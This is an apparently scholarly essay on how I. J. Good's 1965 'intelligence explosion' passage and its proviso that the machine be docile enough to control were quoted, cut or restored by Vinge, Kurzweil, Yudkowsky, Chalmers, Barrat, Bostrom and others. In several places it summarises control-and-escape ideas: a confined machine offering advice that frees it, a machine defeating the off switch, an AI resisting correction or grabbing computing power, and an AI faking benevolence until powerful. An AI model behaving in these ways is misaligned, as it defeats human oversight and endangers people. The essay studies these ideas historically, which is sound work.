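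Vinge cut the clause beginning with "since", in which Good gave his reason. Anyone who saw that clause a line away from "provided that" would notice that Good's second sentence treats the explosion as enough by itself, while the first does not. Vinge probably cut the clause because the explosion had already appeared a few lines earlier, but without it the two sentences seem to agree, and readers lose the best clue that Good had been inconsistent.

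By adding the forecast, Vinge also turned a conditional argument into a dated prediction. This suited his essay, in which he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By that estimate, Good's date was very likely wrong, although the century had almost seven years left. Vinge quoted Good's forecast without comment. Just before giving these dates, he had conceded the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Good had finished the first draft of his paper in April 1963, almost exactly thirty years before the symposium.

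Despite its faults, Vinge's joined quotation keeps both the proviso and the date. His readers could see that Good had attached a condition to his most famous claim and, after 2000, that Good had been wrong about the timing.

### The revised texts of 1993 and 2003

A slightly different version of the essay appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another text with the same copyright year, has the quotation in the same joined form but corrects "any any man". It omits a sentence from the symposium paper in which Vinge called a proposal by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler "I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, with a dose of caution". As Vinge described it, Drexler proposed holding superhuman machines within rules or physical confinement and examining their results safely.

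Vinge's comment was a little hard on Good, since Vinge had just quoted his condition that the machine would be the last invention only if people could control it. But Drexler proposed precautions that people would take before using the machine, while Good left it to the machine to tell people how to meet his condition. The comment is defensible if it refers to the 1965 paper, but by 1970 Good was cautious enough to want an association to work on safeguards.

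Vinge added comments to the essay in 2003, and Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the annotated text in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, under the title *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013). The quotation now has an ellipsis after "left far behind", followed by the bracketed note "[cites three of his earlier papers]". These mark a cut that was previously unmarked and show that Good had written about the subject before. ("Papers" is loose, because one was a book review and another a lecture.) The forecast sentence still ends at "need make", with no sign that Good went on to give a reason.

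In an endnote, Vinge says that he "took a close look" at Good's paper while preparing the comments and found it "even more insightful than the quote shown here". He was struck by Good's suggestion that people and machines might work together before anyone built an ultraintelligent machine. Good had even proposed chess teams of humans and computers, and had thought of shuffling the pieces' starting positions. In 1993 Vinge had recommended allowing such teams at chess tournaments, as one of several projects in "intelligence amplification", his term for using machines to make people more capable. He didn't credit Good then, presumably because he didn't know or had forgotten that the idea was in a paper he was quoting.

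It is unclear from the endnote how Vinge had put the quotation together ten years earlier. He may have skimmed the paper and copied its two most striking statements, or he may have found them already joined in someone else's work. Either way, he had missed much of what Good wrote in the text replaced by the three dots.

In 2003 Vinge added a comment that his own range of dates still seemed reasonable to him. The deadline in Good's forecast had passed by then, but Vinge left the forecast in the quotation and again did not comment on it.

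### Did Good pursue the disturbing consequences?

In all three texts, Vinge followed the quotation by saying that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not explored its most alarming results. The first part is high praise, because elsewhere in the essay Vinge calls an intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity. He supports the criticism by saying that people could no more use such a machine as a "tool" than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

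The complaint is partly fair when applied to the 1965 paper. Good saw that people might become redundant and that the machine's value might be negative, but he gave these possibilities only a few sentences in a 58-page paper before returning to the brain. The remark about tools is less fair. Good was not thinking of the machine only as a tool, since he asked whether it could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it when it was out of date.

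Vinge's real disagreement with Good is over the proviso, and he argues it later in the essay, where he attacks two ways of controlling a superhuman machine. The first is to lock it up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he writes, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". At that ratio, ten years of thought for the prisoner would be about five minutes' worth for the masters. Good had used the same factor of a million in 1965 for the speed advantage of computers over the brain, and in 1970 he had described a machine that escapes human control by giving advice. Vinge seems to have reached the point independently, since the only work by Good in his source list is the 1965 paper. (He also credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", for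 which he could find no source.)

The second method is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than one without them, so competition between people would favour the more dangerous machines.

Neither argument fully addresses the proviso. A machine that is docile in Good's sense willingly helps people control it, so it might need neither confinement nor restrictive rules. Vinge comes closest to discussing such a machine when he imagines a "willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which he calls a wonderful dream. His argument from competition would count against this machine only if willingness made it less capable, and he doesn't show that it would. He does give a strong reason to think that people could not *force* an unwilling machine to meet Good's condition. Its builders would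 therefore have to make it willing in the first place, a problem Good had not solved in 1965 either.

The verdict is wrong about Good's work as a whole. In 1959 he named human extermination as a possible outcome, and in 1970 he worked through how a machine might defeat the off switch, get rid of its opponents and outlast the human race.

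## The web transcription, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil

In 1993, a reader who wanted to compare Vinge's quotation with Good's text had to find a library that held volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*. In 1999 Robert J. Bradbury, an American technology entrepreneur, put the whole paper, including the proviso, on a free web page. Yet Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, and Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, both ended the "last invention" sentence at the comma before the proviso, though they disagree about where advanced AI will lead. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines and mostly welcomes the prospect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (earlier called the Singularity Institute), is best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone.

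### Bradbury's transcription

According to the credit at the foot of the web version of Good's paper, Bradbury created the page on 13 September 1999 and last changed it on 14 November. He included the mathematical appendix and all the references, and kept the printed page numbers in the table of contents so readers could find their place in the book.

He left the page as a working copy. His note {CHECK SUPERSCRIPT} is still there beside a probability of "108", which is impossible. In the reference list he put {Sp.?} next to "Flery" (Paul Flory, who wrote a textbook on polymers) and left two question marks in place of another author's initial. Other errors look like they came from scanning software. One journal title ends in "Riot." instead of "Biol.", and *Systematic Zoology* appears as "Systematic Zeal."

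A comma can matter in judging the quotations, so the transcription of the passage needs to be accurate. It can be checked independently against Vinge, who quoted most of the passage six years before Bradbury made his page. Apart from Vinge's typing slip and the missing references, the two texts agree word for word, including the proviso. The transcription's figure of 1440 is also right. Good suggests shuffling the chess pieces on the back row, with the bishops on opposite colours, and gives this as the number of essentially different starting positions. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to place the bishops and 180 ways to arrange the other six pieces, which makes 2880, or 1440 if mirror images count as the same.

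Bradbury was a natural collector of papers. In *Remembering Robert Bradbury*, an obituary, Dvorsky (2011) recalls that his ability to cite the literature on extraterrestrial intelligence was "uncanny to the point of absurdity". Bradbury, who died of a stroke at 54, also worked on the causes of ageing and came up with the "Matrioshka brain", a hypothetical computer that would use nearly all the energy of a star. He belonged to the Extropians, a loose movement of people who hoped to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. Dvorsky writes that such ideas influenced Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, among others. This makes it more likely that they knew of Bradbury's collection, but doesn't show that they used his copy of Good.

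On 2 September 1999, eleven days before the date on the page, Bradbury posted *RE: Singularity?* to the Extropians' mailing list (Bradbury, 1999). He disagreed with another member who thought enhancing human intelligence would be very hard. He pointed to news of a gene that had made mice more intelligent, and to brain implants as evidence that people could connect themselves to outside hardware.

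On 7 December, about three weeks after his last change to Good's paper, Bradbury wrote to Yudkowsky about an article on EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. Another member had just suggested that there was probably an Extropian living near any library who would go and copy an article from it. In *Re: EURISKO article obtained*, Bradbury (1999) agreed. He hoped to have all the literature on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence online the next year, openly if he could get permission, and was willing to include "other significant milestones in AI".

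Good's paper was an obvious candidate for that list, and Bradbury had already transcribed it by then. Bradbury (2000) announced in *Moravec article available* that he had put an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec on his Aeiveos website, in a subfolder under Moravec's name within a folder for computing authors. He probably first posted Good's paper in the same part of the site. Yudkowsky had drawn attention to the Moravec article, and Bradbury called him a "super-sluth" for it. So the two were in touch within weeks of Bradbury's transcription of Good's paper, though this doesn't establish when Yudkowsky first read it.

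Other copies of the paper followed. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's institute, had a PDF on his site, Common Sense Atheism, by February 2011. The quotation site organism.earth links to a PDF on yet another site.

### Access and the short quotation

Before 1999, it is reasonable to guess in any particular case that someone left out the proviso because they couldn't get hold of the paper. After 1999, that can't be the whole explanation. For example, organism.earth's page of quotations from Good begins with the paper's opening sentence, continues with the passage up to "ever make", and then includes his remarks about how people and computers could combine their strengths. These remarks come after the passage in Section 2, so whoever first chose them must have had the text on both sides of the proviso, yet the page omits it.

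Vinge, by contrast, kept the proviso in 1993, when he had no web transcription to copy from. Writers with easier access to the paper did not always quote the passage more fully.

Still, a free copy helps only people who look for it, and a silent cut gives them no reason to look.

### A three-page report from Virginia Tech

In 2005 Good's department, Statistics at Virginia Tech, issued a technical report with the same title as his 1965 paper. The university's catalogue lists Good's report as number 05-3 and dates it 5 March, when he was 88. A note describes it as reprinted from *Advances in Computers*, but the catalogue gives its length as three pages, while the original has 58.

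The report may be an extract, because it is catalogued as three pages long and the whole paper would need more than 50,000 characters on each page. But the page count could be a cataloguing error, and a reprint is normally complete. The abstract is the start of Good's introduction, which a cataloguer could have copied from either an extract or the full paper, so it doesn't show which one the report is.

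The difference affects how much of the passage the report contains. If the report has only the first three pages of the printed paper, it covers pages 31 to 33. Section 2 begins on page 33, so the report would include at least the start of the passage, but perhaps not the end of the "last invention" sentence. If the report is complete, Good's department reissued the proviso in the same year that Kurzweil's book appeared without it. Someone would have to open the PDF to find out. Anyone who reads only the catalogue entry will read that human survival depends on the machine, but will find nothing about the last invention or its condition.

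### Kurzweil's three epigraphs

Kurzweil quotes Good in the first chapter of his book, in a section with the same title as the book. The section opens with three epigraphs. In the first, the computer scientist Mark Miller says things are going to be "really different". The second is a paragraph from Vinge's 1993 essay, about what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. The third is Good's passage, including the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the intelligence explosion and the "last invention" claim. It ends with a full stop after "ever make", where Good had a comma followed by the proviso.

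The cut is more noticeable because Good's definition comes just after a paragraph by Vinge that ends with a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Readers have just seen control described as something people will lose, and the quotation from Good omits his own remark about it. Together, the two epigraphs suggest that only Vinge worried about control.

Neither the cut nor the removal of the three references from the middle is marked, although Kurzweil's book does mark omissions elsewhere. Two of the epigraphs to the next chapter have dots where words are missing and square brackets around added words. The full stop after "ever make" may just be ordinary publishing practice. Dropping words from the middle without dots is harder to reconcile with the other epigraphs, but it does less harm.

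Kurzweil could have taken the wording from the printed volume, Bradbury's page or someone else's quotation. The Vinge essay that supplied the second epigraph also quotes Good's words, with the proviso. That essay is on a website of Kurzweil's writings, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, so Kurzweil's readers could easily find at least one longer version of the quotation.

Kurzweil gives Good one sentence in the main text of that section. He first explains what "singularity" means in mathematics and in the physics of black holes, then credits von Neumann with first using the word for a break in human history. He then writes that Good, in the 1960s, described an intelligence explosion that results when intelligent machines design their next generation "without human intervention".

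This is a fair summary of the explosion, except that it adds that people would have no part in the design work. Good doesn't say that in the passage, and in his 1959 version people set the machine to that work. Kurzweil's sentence doesn't mention the "last invention", so his readers get that claim only from the epigraph, which states it unconditionally.

### Good's explosion inside Kurzweil's singularity

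Kurzweil then lists 37 principles of the singularity, from the falling price of computing to the spread of intelligence through the universe. Three of them resemble Good's argument: machines that can do engineering will be able to change their own designs, they will improve themselves in a cycle that unaided people can't follow, and the cycle will get faster.

But Kurzweil uses the explosion differently. In Good's passage, everything starts with the first ultraintelligent machine, so Good needs the explosion to explain how the world changes. Kurzweil thinks technical progress has been accelerating since long before computers, and that its rate now doubles every decade. He brings in self-improving machines to answer the objection that progress can't keep accelerating once it is too fast for people to keep up with. Without the explosion, Kurzweil's account would still include a long acceleration,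 though it might stall at the limits of human thinking.

Kurzweil also has people do the improving. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and working a thousand times as fast, so that they do a millennium's work in a year. They would first make themselves more intelligent still. At a million times the speed, he says, an hour would bring a century of progress (a million hours is about 114 years). As in Good's passage, each generation produces a more intelligent one, but Kurzweil's designers have mostly nonbiological brains and still count as people.

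That makes Good's "last invention" sentence an odd epigraph. It contrasts "man", who can stop inventing, with the machine that takes over. Kurzweil expects the contrast to disappear, because "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". If he is right, future humans will go on inventing faster than ever, and there will be no clear line between who has to be docile and who is in control. In Kurzweil's picture, Good's sentence best fits the people who choose not to merge with machines.

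Kurzweil expects that the superhuman intelligences "will appear to be our devoted servants" to those people, and that looking after them will take up only a trivial part of the machines' powers. He is predicting something very similar to the cooperation that Good's proviso made a condition. He reasons that the new intelligence will grow out of human civilisation and respect where it came from, but this is more a hope about its values than an account of how anyone would instil them.

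Kurzweil has characters express the opposite view in a dialogue at the end of the chapter. "Charles Darwin" points out that a machine more intelligent than people should be able to design its own next generation, which is Good's argument in brief. "Ned Ludd", named after the legendary machine-breaker, calls this a precarious runaway and wouldn't want to get in the machines' way. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, promises to revere unenhanced humans. Molly, who speaks from 2004, answers that she had not been hoping to become a "revered pet". The worry behind the proviso therefore comes up a few pages after the epigraph, but without any link to Good. The book's eighth chapter also has a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI, so the cut does not mean that Kurzweil ignored the danger.

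### The 2024 sequel

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil begins his account of AI's early history with Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. He then covers the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, and the rule-based programs of the next three decades. He says that he entered MIT in 1965, the year on Good's paper, but does not mention Good or the passage in these opening pages.

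Kurzweil includes related ideas under other names. The Dartmouth proposal, which he quotes, predates Good's 1959 lecture by a few years and aims to find out how machines could "improve themselves". Kurzweil also describes AI as the field that "would ultimately automate every other field". This is close to the "last invention" claim, but it is about which jobs machines can do, while Good's sentence is about what people need.

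This time Kurzweil also attaches a condition to the good outcome. He writes that people will transform life for the better by 2045 if they meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, but that if they fail, "our very survival is in question". His condition depends on what people do, whereas Good's proviso depends on the machine's docility. Readers of the 2005 epigraph could not have learned of any condition from Good's words as Kurzweil printed them.

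### Yudkowsky's version of the paragraph

One of the epigraphs to Kurzweil's second chapter comes from *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 as a teenager. His name appears as "Yudnowsky" in the online copy of the book. He wrote, "Our sole responsibility is to produce something smarter than we are", and added that any problems beyond that "are not ours to solve".

The young Yudkowsky doesn't mention Good in the lines that Kurzweil prints, but his idea closely resembles the "last invention" claim and is more extreme. He gave people one task and left everything else to the machine, with no condition on how it would behave.

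By 2013 Yudkowsky had long since changed his mind about that. His report on the intelligence explosion opens by quoting what he calls "the paragraph" in Good's paper, but he prints only two of its five sentences and the first half of a third. He leaves out the references, the proviso and both remarks on science fiction, and marks none of the cuts. His text is the same as Kurzweil's, but that is weak evidence that either copied the other or that they shared a source, because the sentence they both cut short has only one comma, which is the natural place to stop.

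In the PDF, the title of Good's paper links to a page on a site called Accelerating Future. The page's address suggests that it holds a copy of the paper, in which case readers could follow the link to find the missing half-sentence. The report also appears in the 2013 book of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on how quickly AI would take off.

It is a little misleading for Yudkowsky to introduce a shortened text as "the paragraph", but he needs only the definition and the explosion for most of his discussion. He wants to know whether an explosion would happen and how fast, and he doesn't argue in his introduction about whether people would still need to invent things. He could have ended the quotation at "left far behind" without losing anything. Instead, he quoted another half sentence, which included a claim he didn't use but not the condition Good had attached to it.

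Yudkowsky's own summary of Good's thesis differs slightly from the passage. In the abstract, a "sufficiently advanced" machine could build a smarter version of itself, the new version could do the same, and this could continue until a version vastly exceeds human intelligence. Like Clarke in 1968, Yudkowsky has the process start before the machine is ultraintelligent. This claim is more ambitious than Good's, but Yudkowsky makes it more tentatively, replacing Good's "would" and "unquestionably" with "could".

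### How Yudkowsky questions "unquestionably"

Right after the quotation, Yudkowsky remarks that many people have since questioned "Good's unquestionable". He questions it by asking what return an AI would get if it invested its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He borrows the number *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one.

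Suppose each improvement to a machine allows another *k* times as large. If *k* stays at one half, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds twice the first improvement. If *k* stays at 0.9, the limit is ten times the first improvement. The total grows without limit only if *k* stays at one or above. Good's "unquestionably" therefore depends on the value of *k*, which he doesn't discuss in the passage.

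Yudkowsky describes three positions on what the value might be:

| Yudkowsky's name | *k* | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fizzle | below one | each gain takes exponentially more computing | AI isn't worth its cost for most skilled thinking, and life goes on much as before |
| Intelligence combustion | slightly above one | clever people have reinvested their discoveries for decades, and the economy has grown only exponentially | growth speeds up gradually, until the economy doubles in between a month and a year |
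| Intelligence explosion | well above one, with quick returns | an AI could enlarge and redesign its own "brain", which people have never been able to do | the first AI to manage it pulls far ahead |

In the fizzle, an AI that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). With natural logarithms and 1,000 units of work, the first return is 6.908. If the AI adds this to its original 1,000 units and tries again, it gets 6.915, and a third attempt gives the same result to three decimal places. The AI does improve itself, as Good said it would, but only very slightly.

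The rest of Good's paper would have been useful to Yudkowsky here. In the fizzle scenario, human beings are cheaper to produce than AI, so nobody uses AI to replace most skilled workers. That is Bowden's objection, and Good's "double the cost" reply to it is a guess at the kind of return Yudkowsky is asking about. In support of the explosion, Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to reach *Homo erectus*. Good similarly wrote that most of the struggle would be to build a machine as intelligent as an ape. Yudkowsky mentions neither of Good's points in his introduction. Apart from the quotation, he gives only a footnote on Good's life, which covers his original name, his work with Turing and the Good-Turing method of estimating frequencies.

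### Control in Yudkowsky's introduction

Yudkowsky starts from the first man-made nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. Its *k* was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The growth was this slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the other neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

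Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend Fermi's pile as an argument by analogy, but the example is about control at least as much as growth. Fermi understood neutrons and uranium well enough to pull out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time and predict the point at which the reaction would sustain itself. Yudkowsky writes that people have no such understanding of how a mind's abilities depend on its design. The comparison reflects badly on Good, whose proviso relies on the machine to tell people how to control it after they have built it.

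Six pages after quoting Good without the docility condition, Yudkowsky adds that uranium "will not try to shove the rod back out". An AI might resist control in this way, because a rational agent looks for ways around whatever obstructs its aims. Depending on its preferences, these could include stealing computing power. A machine that is docile in Good's sense would not resist control, so Yudkowsky is describing a machine that fails the condition missing from the quotation.

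In a footnote on the explosion scenario, Yudkowsky writes that whether an AI's great power turns out well or badly would depend "strictly on the AI's goal system". That may depend on whether its programmers have solved the problem of "Friendly AI", his name for an AI with goals that are good for people, and he refers readers to a chapter he published in 2008. The footnote is closer to Good's 1959 advice about the machines' aims than to the proviso, but like the proviso it makes a good outcome conditional. Yudkowsky thought the point important enough to include in a discussion of growth rates.

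## Philosophy papers, popular books and policy writing, 2010 to 2026

Yudkowsky referred his readers to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, who had quoted Good in the same shortened form three years earlier. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers credits Good with "the basic argument" and quotes his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the intelligence explosion and the "last invention" claim. He puts a full stop after "ever make" and doesn't mark that he left out the proviso and the references.

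Chalmers had probably seen the proviso. In a footnote he takes an anecdote about von Neumann from Vinge's 1993 essay, where it comes shortly before the quotation from Good, proviso included. He also says that Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. That date isn't in the passage, so Chalmers had probably read either Good's Conclusions or Vinge's joined quotation. (Good had called it "more probable than not", which is weaker than a prediction.)

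### From a paragraph to numbered premises

Chalmers explains why an ultraintelligent machine should be able to improve on itself, which Good leaves readers to work out. People designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are. Chalmers then restates the argument with three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His numbered premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He uses Good's reasoning to support the step from AI+ to AI++. He defends the step from AI to AI+ by pointing out that computer technology always advances. Good had defended roughly the same step against Bowden with his guess of "double the cost".

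Good's machine *far* surpasses everyone, while Chalmers's AI+ only has to surpass the most intelligent person. Chalmers therefore argues for an intelligence explosion starting from a weaker machine, but this leaves him more open to the objection that the team who built it might still be better designers.

He distinguishes more carefully than Good between what a machine could do and what it would do. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. His examples are disasters, active prevention and disinclination. The machine in Good's science-fiction story, which won't design its replacement because it wants to keep its job, is a case of disinclination.

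So Chalmers dropped Good's proviso, which determines whether people could stop inventing after the explosion. The condition he put into his own argument determines whether the explosion happens at all. He concludes only that there will be AI++, which is not about what people need to invent, so he could have ended the quotation at "left far behind". He does take the danger seriously, listing "an end to the human race" among the possible results and later discussing how people might improve the chances of a good outcome.

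Chalmers also deals with speed, which Good left open. He describes a "speed explosion", an idea he credits to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that processors double in speed every two years, and that machines of human-level intelligence then take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

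2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

If each generation is also 10 percent more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers grants that the laws of physics rule this out, though he thinks they allow both to go far above the human level. He treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as independent, and he reserves the word "singularity" for the intelligence explosion Good described, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

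### A comma as evidence of copying

Others adopted Chalmers's usage. The book draft of *Ethics and Superintelligence* always uses "singularity" to mean "Good's predicted intelligence explosion", and gives Chalmers's definition of AI a few lines later. It also quotes Good with the same unmarked cut.

The writers seem more likely to have copied the passage from Chalmers than to have gone back to Good. Chalmers prints the comma after "intelligence explosion" outside the closing quotation mark, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky print it inside. The draft also has it outside, as does MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an undated page from Yudkowsky's institute that recommends Chalmers's paper as further reading. Publishers move commas to suit their house style, so the punctuation proves little by itself, but the cut is also the same and Chalmers's name appears close by.

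MIRI's page leaves out the proviso, which is odd because MIRI makes the same point at length further down. MIRI writes that a superintelligent machine could solve people's problems "if programmed with the right motivations" and could exterminate people if not. It adds that a weak AI might fake benevolence until it was powerful, which would make testing for safety very hard.

MIRI's argument also requires a less capable machine than Good's. Good defined his machine as one that surpasses people at all intellectual activities, while MIRI needs only one that surpasses them at designing artificial intelligences. Such a machine would be enough for a feedback loop, and it could still be poor at everything else.

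*The Singularity* (2012), a post about Chalmers's argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, also has the silent cut, with a link after the quotation. Just before quoting Good, the blogger says that a machine might be intelligent without being powerful. If so, people might not need it to be docile. But a machine that answers questions has at least the power to persuade, and in Good's 1970 scenario the machine begins its takeover with only that power.

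The short version also appears on history websites. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation at "ever make", as organism.earth does. *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, the transcript of a talk, quotes Good more carefully, keeping the proviso and marking his omitted references with "[...]".

Muehlhauser did more than most to bring back the rest of Good's writing. With Anna Salamon he wrote *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey that Yudkowsky recommended as a compact overview. The survey seems to have been the first article to cite Good's 1970 paper for its discussion of superintelligent machines. Until then, people had mostly noticed that paper because Good let slip some details of his wartime work in it. Readers of the survey could then follow the reference to Good's account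 of how a machine might get round the off switch, even if they had never seen the proviso.

### Barrat's "proof" and his correction

Barrat introduced the passage in 2013 as a "simple and elegant proof". The argument has too many unstated assumptions to be a proof, but his view of it as one explains why he wanted readers to see the text. He printed the three usual parts and marked the cut with dots.

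Barrat's paraphrase goes further than Good. He writes that after the intelligence explosion man wouldn't have to invent anything else, because "all his needs would be met by machines". Good had claimed only that people would not need to invent. If a machine invented a medicine, people would still depend on the machine being willing to provide it. Barrat assumes that willingness, and Good had added his proviso to avoid assuming it.

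The dots in Barrat's quotation prepare for his own correction. He then complains that writers leave out the opening sentence and the proviso, and he reprints the "last invention" sentence with the proviso in italics.

In the correction, Barrat mistakenly calls the "last invention" sentence the last in the paragraph. In Good's paper, the two sentences on science fiction come after it. Barrat may have looked up the missing half of the sentence while still picturing the shortened paragraph.

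### What Barrat learned in Virginia

Barrat went to Blacksburg, where Good had spent his last four decades, to find out how Good came to think of an intelligence explosion. He wondered whether the idea came from the war. Machines at Bletchley Park had helped to save the world, so perhaps Good expected a much better machine to do it again. Barrat's conjecture would explain Good's opening sentence rather well, but he admits that there is no direct link between Bletchley and the idea of an intelligence explosion.

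He has better evidence for neural networks. In a 1996 interview with his former pupil David Banks, Good said that reading about them had prompted him to write the paper. He had thought networks with "ultraparallel working" were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

Barrat's chronology isn't quite right, however, because Good had already written in his 1959 lecture on perceptrons that an "explosion" would clearly occur. Barrat says IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, dates the first talks to two years later, and concludes that this is when the intelligence explosion "was born". The idea is at least three years older than those talks, but its connection with neural networks still holds and is, if anything, closer than Barrat thought.

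Barrat also quotes Good's 1962 essay on social implications, one of the three works that Good cited in the middle of the passage. Good wrote there that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and that they would need to, to make up for "the problems created by their own existence". He expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient low-grade robots. Readers who never see the references also miss this argument.

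### The "extinction" note

Barrat's most striking discovery concerns the opening sentence. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since 1980, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. On Barrat's last day in Blacksburg, she gave him papers that included a short third-person biography Good had written of himself when he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. According to Barrat, nobody read it out at the ceremony, and probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

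In the lines Barrat prints, Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says he wrote it during the Cold War. He "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction.'" His reason is that, because of international competition, people cannot prevent the machines from taking over, and he "thinks we are lemmings."

The wording comes from Barrat, who marks one omission and adds a few words of his own in square brackets. He gets some details of Good's life wrong. He puts Good in "Hut 18" at Bletchley Park, where Turing's naval codebreakers were in Hut 8, and gives his year of birth as 1915, which doesn't fit with his own statement that Good died at ninety-two. But here Barrat was copying from a sheet of paper that he had with him. The content also fits Good, since the note contains two sentences from the introduction to the 1965 paper, including the joke about the *deus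 ex machina*, and both are accurate apart from a hyphen in "ultra-intelligent". There is little reason to doubt that Good wrote the note, although only Pendleton's copy, or whatever Good sent to the IEEE, could confirm the exact words.

The note is a private remark that Good made in his eighties and never developed into an argument. Taken literally, his substitution gives "The *extinction* of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which means that people will die out only if somebody builds the machine early. Good surely meant that building it would probably kill them. The reversal works better as a joke than as a literal statement, and the serious claim is in the next sentence, about competition.

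That claim is new. In 1965 Good wrote that people would need to invent nothing more after the machine, provided it was docile. In 1970 he hoped people would work out safeguards by 1980. By 1998 he thought rivalry between countries would defeat any such effort. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would favour the more dangerous machines, though Good doesn't mention him in the lines Barrat prints.

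Barrat calls the note a U-turn, partly because he had always grouped Good with optimists like Kurzweil. Good had reversed the opening sentence, but he didn't discover the danger late in life. In 1959 he had written about the "extermination of the human race" and in 1970 about people becoming extinct. Barrat himself had just used the proviso to show that Good was "acutely aware" that such machines could turn out badly. More accurately, Good had long considered both outcomes possible and came to think the bad one more likely.

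The change was never made in the paper. Virginia Tech's abstract for the 2005 report still begins with "The survival of man", but reprints normally keep the original text, so this isn't evidence that Good had returned to his earlier view.

### Bostrom keeps the sentence whole

The philosopher Nick Bostrom quoted the passage a year after Barrat, in *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what might happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. In the extract on the reading site Bookmate, he calls the passage "oft-quoted" and includes the definition, the explosion, the "last invention" claim and the proviso. He stops at the end of Good's sentence, so he doesn't need an ellipsis there. Like almost every version, the extract omits Good's references without marking the cut.

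Bostrom claims less for the passage than Barrat did. He writes that Good "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects" of the scenario. In the extract, he doesn't call the passage a proof, comment on the proviso, or mention that other people leave the proviso out.

Barrat tells his readers that the proviso exists, that writers usually drop it, and why it matters. Bostrom quotes the whole sentence, but his readers may not notice the proviso in its last sixteen words. Bostrom's book is still the safer source for anyone who copies the quotation without reading on, because Barrat's indented quotation stops before the proviso and his correction comes several paragraphs later.

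*Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, 2015), a case for students preparing for an ethics competition, quotes Good's proviso in its first paragraph. The case is about whether people could make a superintelligent machine treat them well. Connolly and colleagues doubt that a theory of ethics would be enough. A machine that set out to minimise suffering might painlessly kill everyone, since without people there is no human suffering. They also suggest that a superintelligent machine could by definition outsmart its "human nannies". Both points make the proviso look harder to meet, and students could hardly discuss it if the quotation had stopped at "ever make".

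The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy ended his quotation earlier in the passage than any of the other writers. He stopped mid-sentence, at "intelligence explosion", and put a full stop there without marking the cut. This distorted the passage less than most of the other cuts did, because he left out the "last invention" claim along with its condition. He quoted Good only to set him beside two contemporaries with similar ideas. Marvin Minsky had written that programs with a real capacity for self-improvement would begin a rapid evolution, and von Neumann that automata above a critical size could produce others more complex than themselves. Yampolskiy also mentioned the objection that starting the process might take greater than human ability, in which case people could not build the first machine.

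### The Omega Team acts on the passage

The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opens *Life 3.0* with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company that has built an AI called Prometheus. The Omegas have made it especially good at programming AI systems because they "had bought the intelligence explosion argument", which Tegmark then quotes in Good's words, including the proviso. The magazine Nautilus published the story in September 2017 as *The Last Invention of Man*, a title that omits the word "need" and the proviso.

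The Omegas' plan doesn't quite follow Good's argument. When they start Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but so much faster that it gets through thousands of person-years of work. It finishes its first redesign by ten, and by two in the afternoon version 5.0 is far beyond the Omegas' performance targets. By nightfall they are using version 10.0 to make money. The explosion therefore begins below the human level, as it nearly does in Clarke's essay, and speed replaces the superior intellect in Good's definition.

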